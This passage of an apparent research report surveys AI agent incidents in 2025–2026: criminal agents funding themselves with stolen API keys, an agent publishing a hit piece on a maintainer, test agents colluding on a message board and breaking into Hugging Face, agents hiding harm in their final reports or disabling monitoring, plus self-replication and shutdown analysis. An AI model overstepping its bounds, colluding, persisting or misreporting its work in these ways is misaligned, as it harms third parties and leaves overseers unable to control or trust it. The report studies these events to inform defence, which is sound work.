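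An agent that Amazon recorded came closer to that. On a decoy posing as a server that connects AI models to tools, it found fake cloud login details, tested them within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). It set up scheduled tasks to keep its access to the machine and requested a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the agent was acting on its own, and its operator may have told it to set up the tasks and request the key. Even so, it was trying to keep a machine and gain access to a model without a person visibly directing each step, on a system outside its operator's control.

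An agent that depends on unprotected servers would have a lot of competition. Clubic reports that half of Amazon's new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours two years earlier. The agent would probably share its server with other intruders, and the slower the machine became, the sooner its owner would look for the cause.

### Stolen keys that pay for more theft

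The best example of agents funding themselves comes from Amazon's report on ARTEX, an attack program that many criminals were using by late 2026. CJ Moses writes on the company's security blog that Amazon's decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents treated the decoys as ordinary model services and sent them their working memory, which included records of earlier attacks.

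The largest operation in those records stole API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid model and identify the account to bill. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how the agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took any keys they found, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys to pay for the model that they used to look for more keys. Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation". The records name hundreds of targets.

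Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that the model use would have cost about $600,000. That is enough for about 120 campaigns the size of Cairn, which used an estimated $5,000 worth. Few keys have limits that high, and an owner who notices the bill can cancel the key within minutes. An agent with many keys can keep running if it loses one.

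This happened outside a laboratory, but the evidence comes largely from the agents' own notes, and agents sometimes record successes they didn't have. Amazon cautions that not every target in the records was breached. Cybernews says the campaign started on 3 October and Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. Moses gives these as the dates of the captured requests, so the operation may have begun earlier or gone on longer.

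The operators also kept some control over the agents. They told them which countries to work through and in what order, ruled out targets in mainland China, and had them grade each key by what it gave access to. These agents were somewhere between directed and unattended, but they no longer depended on the operators' money. If the operators had been arrested, the agents could have kept running as long as the operators' machines stayed on and the pool still contained working keys.

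Amazon's agents could pay for a model, but the published accounts don't describe them installing copies of themselves on new machines. In Palisade's experiment, agents did install copies, but on machines that the researchers had chosen, equipped and paid for. An agent using stolen keys could move only its text files to a new machine and call a hosted model from there, so that machine would not need graphics chips, the scarcest item in the spread calculation. However, the companies selling the models could again cut the agent off.

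## How often have agents gone beyond what anyone told them to do?

By October 2026, researchers had collected 90 publicly reported cases since the start of 2025 in which an agent did harm or broke its bounds with no attacker involved. California says OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing. Some of these agents were launched by people for ordinary work, and others were being tested at AI companies. Nobody has reported an agent that its operator or developer could not stop. Even so, these cases are the main challenge to the claim that early rogue AI will mostly be agents that people launched on purpose.

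### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

The most disputed case concerns an agent called MJ Rathbun. An anonymous person launched it on OpenClaw to find open-source projects and contribute code to them. In February 2026 it submitted a change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him.

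Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from its public record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to that Friday morning. The agent published its article about him eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He gave the agent a virtual machine and its own accounts, and had it schedule its own checks for new projects and replies. His messages to it were mostly short, such as "What code did you fix?" He says he did not start the article or read it before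 it went online. He also says that when the agent told him about the negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally.

He also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English with no tricks for defeating a model's safety training. It called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and forbade little except being an "asshole" and leaking private information. Shambaugh can easily see how an agent with that file would write a rant about someone who had rejected its code.

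Parts of the operator's account are hard to check. He is anonymous, and he has a reason to say that the software wrote a defamatory article by itself. The activity record shows that the agent ran around the clock, but it would look the same if he had typed one instruction to hit back at critics. The personality file invited the agent to rewrite it, so the published version doesn't show which lines were his. The agent's own comments don't resolve this. In one, it said both that its operator had told it after the article to stop wasting tokens on arguments and that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

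The operator had also rotated among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, an odd precaution for a harmless experiment. He left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh still believes him about the article, and thinks he was too interested in the attention to switch the agent off.

If the operator's account is true, a person gave the agent a task and the agent did harm that nobody had told it to do. In that case it was unattended but not rogue in the strict sense, because the operator could have stopped it on any of those six days. Shambaugh could not stop it, and until the operator came forward he had nobody to ask. If the account is false, somebody used an agent to harass a stranger, which makes this a deliberate launch. A person launched MJ Rathbun either way, so the case supports the broad claim about human-launched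 agents, but it supports the narrower claim about people who intend harm only if the operator is lying.

### AI companies' own agents

The largest developer incident grew out of ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests that OpenAI ran on its own models. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that should have been isolated. Some agents that could not complete their tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes. One of them opened a message board with a request for help on an impossible task, and about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

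In July about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over a weekend, they reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved into several of the company's internal clusters. Nobody had told them to do this. METR read their messages and transcripts and concluded that they "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not named every model involved, saying only that they included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model it had not yet released.

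Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in July and August. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) compares 22 incidents, including at least one at each of these companies that happened during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. In those incidents, the test's imaginary target happened to match a real system, and the agent attacked the real one.

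The agents differed in what they did next. Google's Gemini broke into three real targets and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model also stopped, but only after compromising a machine unrelated to its task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command, and it tried seven more times.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal holding statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Bouke, OpenAI did not discover this until 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the event. The Australian government then opened an investigation.

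California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company told the attorney general's office it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports.

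IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Press accounts don't give the definition of "lost control" used in the count, so it could cover anything from a stray web request to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. In its published reply, OpenAI does not dispute the figure but says that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

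### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

In six of the 22 incidents that Bouke compares, the agent could not finish its task within its rules, and in nine others it is unclear from the reports whether it could. The best numbers come from ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks and 7% were among the 700 solved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47). We can't calculate from this how often an agent broke out per attempt, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts.

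Bouke's model explains why impossible tasks are so risky. Suppose an agent cannot complete its task, and each attempt carries a constant probability e that it oversteps its bounds, g that it gives up, and d that a monitor shuts it down. The probability that it eventually oversteps is then e / (e + g + d). If e is 1% and the other two are zero, the agent is certain to overstep eventually and has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 attempts. If g is also 1%, the eventual chance falls to 50%, and the chance within 100 attempts falls to 43%.

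A breakout is more likely in tests with more agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out and the agents act independently, a test with 20,000 of them has an 86% chance of at least one breakout. Bouke points out that agents sharing a message board are not independent.

Developers can change most of these numbers. In 19 of the 22 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open internet connection, which a company can close. Letting agents stop and flag a problem can also help. In ImpossibleBench, a test whose tasks contradict their own instructions, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for human review.

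Almost nobody publishes how many runs went without incident, but the UK's AI Security Institute has. In August 2026 it reported that agents in its hacking tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%. Some of the actions affected real people and organisations. According to Bouke, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent in some runs to wrongly conclude that no solution existed. The 8% therefore applies to capable hacking agents in a partly misconfigured test, and an office assistant would presumably overstep far less often.

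### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested whether the published explanations of such incidents are right. Their system, ROGUE-AI, used AI agents to collect 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and check them against the most detailed source available. They kept 199 incidents in which an agent's own decision had caused the harm or breach. For some of these, other agents built two offline copies of the situation, identical except that one lacked the hazard named in the report as the cause. Current models then did the task in both copies. Ordinary code inspected the files, accounts and messages to decide whether harm had occurred, rather than relying on what the agent said it had done.

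In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although its user had ordered a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In a copy of this setup, current models wiped the records in about half the sessions, but they lost none in 15 sessions when the copy used a temporary database instead. The result depends heavily on the model, since one of OpenAI's did no damage in 60 further attempts.

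The team built 108 such replications of 96 incidents. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. The paper's headline figure is that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm, but the five models reproduced it at least once in only 57 of the 108 during the main runs. Another 39 reproduced it only after later corrections to the setup or with older, weaker models, and 23 of those did so only because a weaker model made the mistake. Many of the reports therefore describe errors that current models no longer make.

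The team could recreate only the beginning of the Hugging Face incident. They ran 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because another agent had the key they needed. When a configuration file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of these 35 stuck agents posted requests on it. When the file mentioned a read-only service instead, none did. In another version with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. No agent left its sandbox, so the experiment supports the account of how the agents in the incident began to coordinate, but not the account of how they got out.

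Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real harm outside a demonstration or a company's own evaluation, and 62 of those had no attacker. An "attacker" here is someone who manipulates somebody else's agent, for instance by planting instructions on a web page. Wang and colleagues left out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, as most of the criminal agents did. Their figures therefore show that careless use causes more reported harm than attacks on agents, but not whether it causes more than criminals who launch their own.

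Most of the 62 also involved no defiance. An agent that wipes a database because it mistook it for a test copy, for example, has exceeded its instructions by accident. Data loss was the most common harm, in 32 of the 72 cases, usually because the agent acted on the wrong target or took a drastic step that nobody had required it to confirm. Two models' transcripts from the replications contained 164 harmful sessions, and in none of them did the agent mention the danger in its text before acting.

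METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, which is closer to what people usually mean by a rogue system. Twenty-five involved some deception as well as overreach. In five, the agent's attempts to hide what it had done could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. It also judged that an agent trying to resist a determined effort to shut it down would go well beyond what it had seen.

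METR first gathered these cases for a report covering February and March 2026, and the finding about monitoring may already be out of date. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

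### Why the lists disagree

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) looks like the most balanced catalogue. Its 487 records, up to early September 2026, include 92 attacks in the wild that did real harm and 87 harmful failures with no adversary. Counting only generative AI systems that acted themselves, which excludes self-driving machines and attacks that merely targeted an AI, leaves 44 attacks and 34 failures. Attacks narrowly outnumber failures in both counts, but Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies, since they depend on who publishes. Each campaign also gets one record however many victims it has, so an operation that broke into a hundred companies would count the same as one deleted database. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security for agents.

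Criminal launches are in one respect easier to see than the other kinds, because security companies look for them. The companies' decoy servers can record an agent that attacks them, but not one that deletes its own user's photographs.

AI companies hold nearly all the evidence about their own agents and decide what to release. Of the 44 cases in METR's list, 21 come from reports Anthropic publishes with its models, and 13 of those concern one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models may overstep more often than others, or Anthropic may document more of the incidents. METR warns that companies could have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Disclosure also comes late. The earliest outside effect from the developer tests Bouke lists occurred in October 2025, and the public learned of it in September 2026.

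Careless use probably has the largest gap between what happens and what anyone records. A person whose assistant has sent the wrong email has no reason to tell a researcher, and may not know it happened. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the closing message from Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, did the same in 18 of its 49 harmful sessions. A user who relied on those messages would not have known about the harm.

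The rules for inclusion matter just as much. Bouke requires a first-hand report from a developer, an evaluator or a government, and only one of the resulting 22 incidents comes from everyday deployment. Wang and colleagues accept victims' accounts and news stories for much the same period and find 72 incidents with real-world harm. Looser rules can also let in false reports, because journalists like stories about machines out of control. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records.

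### Comparing the routes

| | Launched to do harm | Launched for ordinary work | Under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published count | Several hundred organisations broken into | Most of the 62 harmful incidents without an attacker that Wang and colleagues found | 19 with outside effects in Bouke's list; more than 80 losses of control alleged at OpenAI |
| Early case with real effects | Extortion campaign, mid-2025 | Replit database, July 2025 | October 2025, disclosed September 2026 |
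| Capability of the agent | Modest on each target, large in volume | Ordinary commercial models | The strongest, some of them unreleased |
| Serious published harm | Millions of stolen records, wiped databases | Lost databases, a mistaken payment of about $441,000 | Hugging Face's internal data and credentials |
| Who could stop it | The operator | The operator | The developer or tester |

The broad version of the claim holds up well. Human-launched cases outnumber the rest if "rogue" means outside the control of everyone except the operator and "human-launched" includes agents that people left to run. The Cairn operator alone broke into a hundred companies, which is more than OpenAI's 80 alleged losses of control, even if all of those were intrusions. The lead would be much less certain if we counted campaigns instead of victims, because his break-ins would then be one case and OpenAI's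 would still be 80. Including the many operators of ARTEX would probably restore the lead, but nobody has counted them.

The dates fit a narrower version of the claim, that the first cases come from people who intend harm. The first extortion campaign with real victims came a few months before the first developer's test to have an effect outside the test. That gap is small given how late developers disclose incidents, and finding a single earlier incident in old logs could reverse the order.

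The claim holds up poorly as a statement about capability. The most capable agents to break their bounds were OpenAI's, and the attack on Hugging Face involved more agents acting together than any known criminal operation. This is to be expected if developers have the strongest models first. If "early rogue AI" means the first systems that are dangerous because of their skill, they are likelier to be found in AI companies' test environments than on criminals' servers.

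The claim fails altogether if "rogue" requires that nobody intended the harm, because that leaves only careless use and developer incidents. Careless use accounts for more of the reported harm, but developer tests account for more of the cases in which an agent left its assigned scope or tampered with its constraints to pursue its goal. Wang and colleagues identified 27 such cases, 21 of them from companies' evaluations. Some of that difference arises because testers watch their agents far more closely than ordinary users do.

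On the strict reading, where the operator must also lose control, the count is still zero for every route. The earlier comparison of competing routes used an illustrative rate of one escape from developers every 50 months, which can now be set against the developer incidents. The coverage doesn't include the period over which OpenAI's 80 losses of control took place, but if it was a year, the company had between six and seven a month. To match the illustrative rate, about one in 330 of them would have to end with a system that OpenAI could not recall. For criminals, the comparison assumed one in a million launches. A loss of control in testing is already much closer to an escape than an ordinary launch is, so the share for developers should be higher, but there is no evidence yet to say how much higher.

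## How much time do defenders get after a launch?

A company under attack may have less than three hours from an agent's first probe until the agent gains administrator-level control. People trying to stop a whole operation have had weeks or months, because every agent in the published cases depended on an operator, a model provider or a host that somebody could act against. The extra time has not always helped. Nobody is known to have stopped JadePuffer's operator or the Cairn operator, and criminals were still using ARTEX a month after its author withdrew it.

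### The condition that defenders have to meet

The response window runs from an agent's first visible act to the point after which ordinary measures can no longer stop the agent or undo the harm. Within it, somebody has to notice the agent, decide what to do and then do it. If these steps take times N, D and A, and the window has length W, defenders succeed when

N + D + A < W

Suppose an agent starts probing a small company's website at six in the evening and would have administrator control by nine, about as fast as the quickest intrusions the FBI describes. Monitoring software raises an alarm after 20 minutes. An administrator takes 40 minutes to confirm that the alarm is real and another 30 to disconnect the server. That adds up to an hour and a half, so the agent is cut off before it gains control. If the alarm instead goes to an inbox that nobody checks until eight the next morning,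 it sits unread for nearly 14 hours, and the agent gains control long before anyone responds.

How long a single victim has to respond depends on the harm. A company can restore a deleted database while it still has a good backup, so it may have days. If customer records are stolen, its time runs out when the data leaves, because it can't take back the thief's copy.

The window for acting against the whole operation stays open until the agent can no longer be stopped. Acting late still protects everyone the agent hasn't reached, even if defenders have missed the first window a hundred times.

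Noisy attacks shorten N, but this helps defenders less than one might expect. Google's researchers saw one ARTEX sequence generate 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. In the attack on ConnectWise's customers, sign-in attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026).

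No security team can discuss its response at that speed. Software that blocks suspicious activity automatically reduces D and A to almost nothing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists several cases in which such software stopped attempts to move deeper into a network. It also lists cases in which agents recorded which machines lacked the software.

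### How long six launches ran

| Case | Launched | First noticed, and by whom | Made public | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | By 5 April 2023 | 5 April 2023, by viewers of the operator's own video | 5 April 2023 | Twitter suspended its account on 20 April; when the program itself stopped is unknown |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | November 2025 | Anthropic closed the accounts over about ten days |
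| MJ Rathbun | Unknown | February 2026, by Scott Shambaugh, the target of its article | February 2026 | The operator, six days after the article |
| JadePuffer | Unknown | Date unknown, by Sysdig | July 2026 | Unknown; the operator was active again by 20 July |
| Cairn operator | 25 September 2026 | From about 2 October 2026, by Snorre Fagerland of NorForge | 19 October 2026 | Unknown; the agents were still running in mid-October |
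| ARTEX (a program with many operators) | Late July 2026 | Late August 2026, by Google's investigators | 7 October 2026, by CrowdStrike | Nothing; the author withdrew the code on 8 October |

Three of the six launch dates are unknown, so nobody can calculate how long those agents ran before anyone noticed them. The table also leaves out launches that nobody noticed. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats noticing an agent as the first difficulty, because an agent that does no visible harm looks like any other small web application that calls a language model.

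The Cairn operator's dates are the most useful. Reuters reports that his agents had tried more than 1,200 sites by the end of the week before publication, or about 57 a day over three weeks. At a steady pace, they would have tried about 400 sites and broken into more than 30 before Fagerland came across the first exposed Cairn panels. They would have tried another 800 or so while he could see what they were doing. Fagerland could read the operator's records, but he didn't control the operator's machines or model accounts, or the shops' websites.

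Anthropic could do more about GTG-1002 because the group was using its model, which let Anthropic see the traffic and close accounts. It still needed about ten days to find all the accounts. Companies can also overlook their own agents. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its test agents had got into an Australian government portal, even though it had the agent's full records.

### Four places to cut an agent off

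*Personality Self-Replicators* identifies four main ways someone could shut down an agent that has escaped its operator's control: through the computer it runs on, the company supplying its model, its money, or flaws in its software. The same four apply to an agent whose operator refuses to stop it.

A hosting company can switch off a rented server once it knows which one the agent is using. This fails if the agent hides its location or runs on a network of machines with no single owner. Even ordinary rented machines can cause delay. The four machines in Palisade's copying experiment came from three hosting companies, so stopping every copy would have required all three to act, while the agent took less than an hour to reach each new machine.

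Hijacked machines are even harder to deal with, because their owners don't know there is anything to switch off. Finding those owners can take a long time. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 70% of exposed industrial control systems on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records identify the network company and not the owner. If an agent spread to machines like these, defenders would have the machines' addresses but could identify few of their owners.

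The quickest remedy is for the model provider to close the agent's account, but the operator can give the agent another account or switch it to another company's model. An agent on an open-weight model has no provider that can close its account. Vapor Panda, the Chinese espionage group, ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and also used a second commercial model, iTnews reports. The FBI says that DeepSeek's cheap "Flash" models dominate on the attackers' ARTEX installations it has analysed, partly because the models show no visible resistance when operators present the work as security testing.

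Providers can look for heavy token use. CrowdStrike estimated that ARTEX's planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single Vapor Panda intrusion. Much of that was presumably the harness resending the growing record of the task. An operator could spread such traffic over many accounts or break it into requests that look harmless on their own, but either would take some effort.

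Credit card payments by an agent are easy to stop, but cryptocurrency is harder to block. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax suggests that agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones, but is unsure how hard it is to shut down a token. The sums may also be too small to attract attention. The Cairn campaign needed only about $5,000, and *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Check Point found large ARTEX attacks that cost a few hundred dollars. The agents that Amazon caught using stolen keys made no payments of their own to block.

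The remaining option is to disable the agent through a flaw in its own software. Researchers and hackers found many flaws in OpenClaw, though its developers patched them quickly. This looks feasible against ARTEX because its operators have been careless. More than 800 ARTEX systems were open to the internet without a password, according to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. But logging in to a stranger's computer to stop the agents is generally a crime without legal authority, and some of the operators are doing authorised security tests. A criminal could also restart his agents on another machine within minutes.

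Companies that carry internet traffic could also filter some of it. Potential victims can fix the security holes that agents use, so that attacks fail wherever the agents run, but owners are slow to do this. Help Net Security reports that between 5% and 9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, a widely used program for building software, upgrade each month, and that the rate changes little after someone discloses a flaw. At best, half of the servers would take about six months to upgrade. Users of Cleo, a file-transfer program, normally upgraded at a rate of about 2% a month. They moved faster after the US government listed two critical flaws as under active attack and a ransomware gang claimed victims, and by January 2025, 63% of the servers still online had moved to a newer version.

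### What happened after ARTEX's author withdrew it

On 8 October 2026, a day after CrowdStrike reported criminal use of ARTEX, its author, who goes by Autumn-27, made the code unavailable. Autumn-27 denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*) and announced that "No further versions will be released to the public" (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*).

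Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days later, iTnews reports. In early November the FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels and said the number of installations was probably much higher, because others sit behind firewalls. Markovic reports in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* that Microsoft has since warned that both North Korean and Chinese state groups are running the program.

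There were fewer operators than the figure of 1,600 suggests. Censys published a count of 1,465 hosts on 5 November, about 650 of them in two blocks of identically configured machines. Infosecurity Magazine therefore puts the number of distinct-looking installations at roughly 815. Only 155 of the 1,465 hosts were running anything else that Censys classes as a threat. Silas Cutler, who did the research, told TechCrunch that some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers.

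Even so, ARTEX had spread far more widely than similar tools. An earlier one, CyberStrikeAI, was found on only 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February, according to The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026). ARTEX's count of 815 is about 39 times that, though the ratio is rough because different researchers counted the two tools. By November, 70 of the ARTEX hosts were also running CyberStrikeAI, so operators who lost access to one program could carry on with the other.

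No one has published a count from before 8 October, so it is impossible to say whether the withdrawal slowed ARTEX's growth. It couldn't reverse that growth, because anyone who had downloaded the program could keep running it without the author's help, and dozens of copies remained on code-sharing sites. Other people produced modified versions, and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, appeared. The author could stop improving the original, which may matter in time because old attack software becomes easier for security products to recognise.

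Defenders probably had only days after ARTEX's release in late July to stop the program as a whole, before enough people had their own copies. TechRadar reports that one attacker's files were already exposed to the internet by mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. Even if a researcher had found those files on the first day and persuaded ARTEX's author to withdraw the code that evening, the program would already have been public for two or three weeks.

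Hosting companies may have more power over ARTEX than its author does. If one or two companies own the two blocks of identical machines, they could take about 44% of the exposed panels offline. That would quickly reduce the count, but the identical configuration suggests a single customer or product, and criminals may not be running the machines.

### A copy every 54 minutes

ARTEX spread because people installed it. An agent that copied itself could spread without anyone installing it, and a simple calculation shows how little time that might leave defenders.

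Each copy in Palisade's four-machine chain took about 54 minutes. If every copy kept making another at that rate, the number would double 26.7 times in a day, turning one agent into about 107 million copies.

The agents would run out of machines before making that many copies. Censys found 267,915 internet addresses exposing AI-related software in July 2026, and continued doubling would exhaust that many in a little over 16 hours. But the count covers 44 kinds of software, and about 114,000 of the addresses, the largest group, run the automation program n8n, which doesn't need powerful chips. If one in a hundred of the addresses had hardware able to run a model, the copies would use up all 2,700 or so in about ten hours, assuming they could find and break into every one. On these assumptions, the supply of machines would limit the size of the outbreak before any human response was ready.

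Air and colleagues compare their figure for copying speed with the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. They use the 10-day median from the 2024 edition of *M-Trends*, an annual report by the security company Mandiant. The median in the 2025 edition was 11 days. Both editions predate the agent attacks of 2026. The harm from a 10-day delay would depend almost entirely on the doubling time.

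| Time for the number of copies to double | Doublings in ten days | Copies after ten days, on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 267 | Far more than there are machines |
| 12 hours | 20 | About 1 million |
| 1 day | 10 | About 1,000 |
| 2 days | 5 | 32 |
| 5.6 days | 1.8 | 3 or 4 |

The last row comes from a real case of rapid spread, although people did the copying. Help Net Security reports that Censys saw two exposed OpenClaw control panels on 11 January 2026 and 85,478 on 7 April, which works out to an average of one doubling every 5.6 days.

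Even with a median of ten days, somebody could notice a large outbreak much sooner. If each infected machine has the same small chance of discovery every day, and half are discovered within ten days, then among 1,000 infected machines somebody would find a copy about every 20 minutes. An outbreak therefore becomes easier to notice as it grows. But each owner would see only one odd break-in, so somebody would have to connect the reports before anyone knew an agent was spreading. Owners who hadn't noticed anything would still need a warning.

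Discovery could also stop an outbreak if owners remove the copies they find. On the same assumptions, an average copy survives about 14.4 days. By the earlier estimate for realistic targets, each attempt takes 23 hours and has a 4.7% chance of success. A copy working on one target at a time would then make about 15 attempts and produce 0.7 new copies, so the outbreak would die out. But just raising the success rate to 6.7%, or shortening attempts to 16 hours, would be enough for each copy to replace itself before its owner found it.

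Self-copying agents may be easier to spot than the intruders behind the ten-day median. Air and colleagues list the signs: very large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips, new model-serving programs and network scanning. They also explain that a simple alarm might miss the agents, because theirs set up each copy differently and moved the files in several ways, sometimes downloading the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine. An alarm might also miss them at companies that work on AI, which move large models and start new servers every day.

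Speed also matters because removing the easiest agents would leave a population that is harder to stop. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that defenders might suppress a spreading population early, but that once there are many agents, the survivors will be those that happen to be better at surviving. Agents can alter their own files, so later generations could differ from the first.

### What gives defenders longer

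Dependence on a hosted model probably gives defenders the most extra time, because the company hosting it can stop the agent at any point while it runs. This only helps if the company notices the agent, and an operator with several accounts or stolen API keys can reduce the advantage. Open-weight models remove it completely and also let an agent copy its whole model.

The number of operators matters at least as much. GTG-1002 and the Cairn operator were each a single target, so one set of account closures or one arrest could end most of the activity. With ARTEX, A has to include finding and stopping hundreds of people in many countries, and new ones can start in the meantime. A tool's developer can prevent this only by not releasing it.

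Advance planning shortens D, which defenders control more directly than anything else in the condition. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies learn to recognise servers that constantly call model providers, that providers prepare ways to identify and block such agents, and that financial companies decide when an account should trigger stricter identity checks. But thousands of people run legitimate agents that look the same from outside. Any rule strict enough to work within an hour would cut off some legitimate agents, and companies have a commercial reason to avoid that until an outbreak has begun.

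## Can the people behind a launched agent be found?

The people behind a launched agent can sometimes be found, usually because they were careless. Security researchers have traced one operator to a full name and a home internet connection, and another to a nationality. They know many others only by the language they write in. Police in South Korea detained seven people over attacks that mostly used ARTEX. One claimed feature of launched agents is that they have an identifiable operator.

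### Traces that lead to a person

An agent on a hosted model runs under somebody's account. The provider can link that account to a payment card, an email address and the connections used to access it, and companies that rent out servers keep similar records. This tracing fails when the person who launched the agent used somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked several victims using stolen API keys. In such a case, the billing records lead to the owner of the stolen key, who is also a victim.

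The operator's prompts often reveal more. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a log of prompts on the machine that runs them. Talos, Cisco's security research group, has collected many hackers' logs. The hackers had exposed them online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). A conventional hacking tool might leave behind a list of targets, but an agent's log also contains the operator's own words, including his spelling mistakes and any unrelated errands he gave the agent.

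Outsiders usually get these records because somebody leaves a server open, as happened with the Hermes and Cairn operators. Researchers can then read the records without a court order.

The language attackers use is a weaker clue. In July 2026 an attacker using up to eight agents at once spent about four days inside Taiwanese government systems, cracking 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. OODA Loop's *China linked hacker shows AI capabilities in APAC attack* reports that Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, found strong evidence that the attackers used simplified Chinese, which usually points to mainland China, but named no person or group. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that Taiwan confirmed the attack but not which country was responsible.

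A shared language can also make different people look alike. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes someone whose targets included the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party. Hunt.io had written about another Chinese-speaking operator in July, and it distinguished the two by their servers, tools and targets.

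An operator's working hours can suggest a time zone, but an agent works through the night, so only the times of the operator's own messages are useful evidence. The skill shown in an attack used to be a clue too, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable because AI has improved every stage of an attack and people with little training can run campaigns that once took a skilled team.

Some operators publicise what they have done, as those behind ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun did, though neither gave a name.

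### The attacker who wanted help with his résumé

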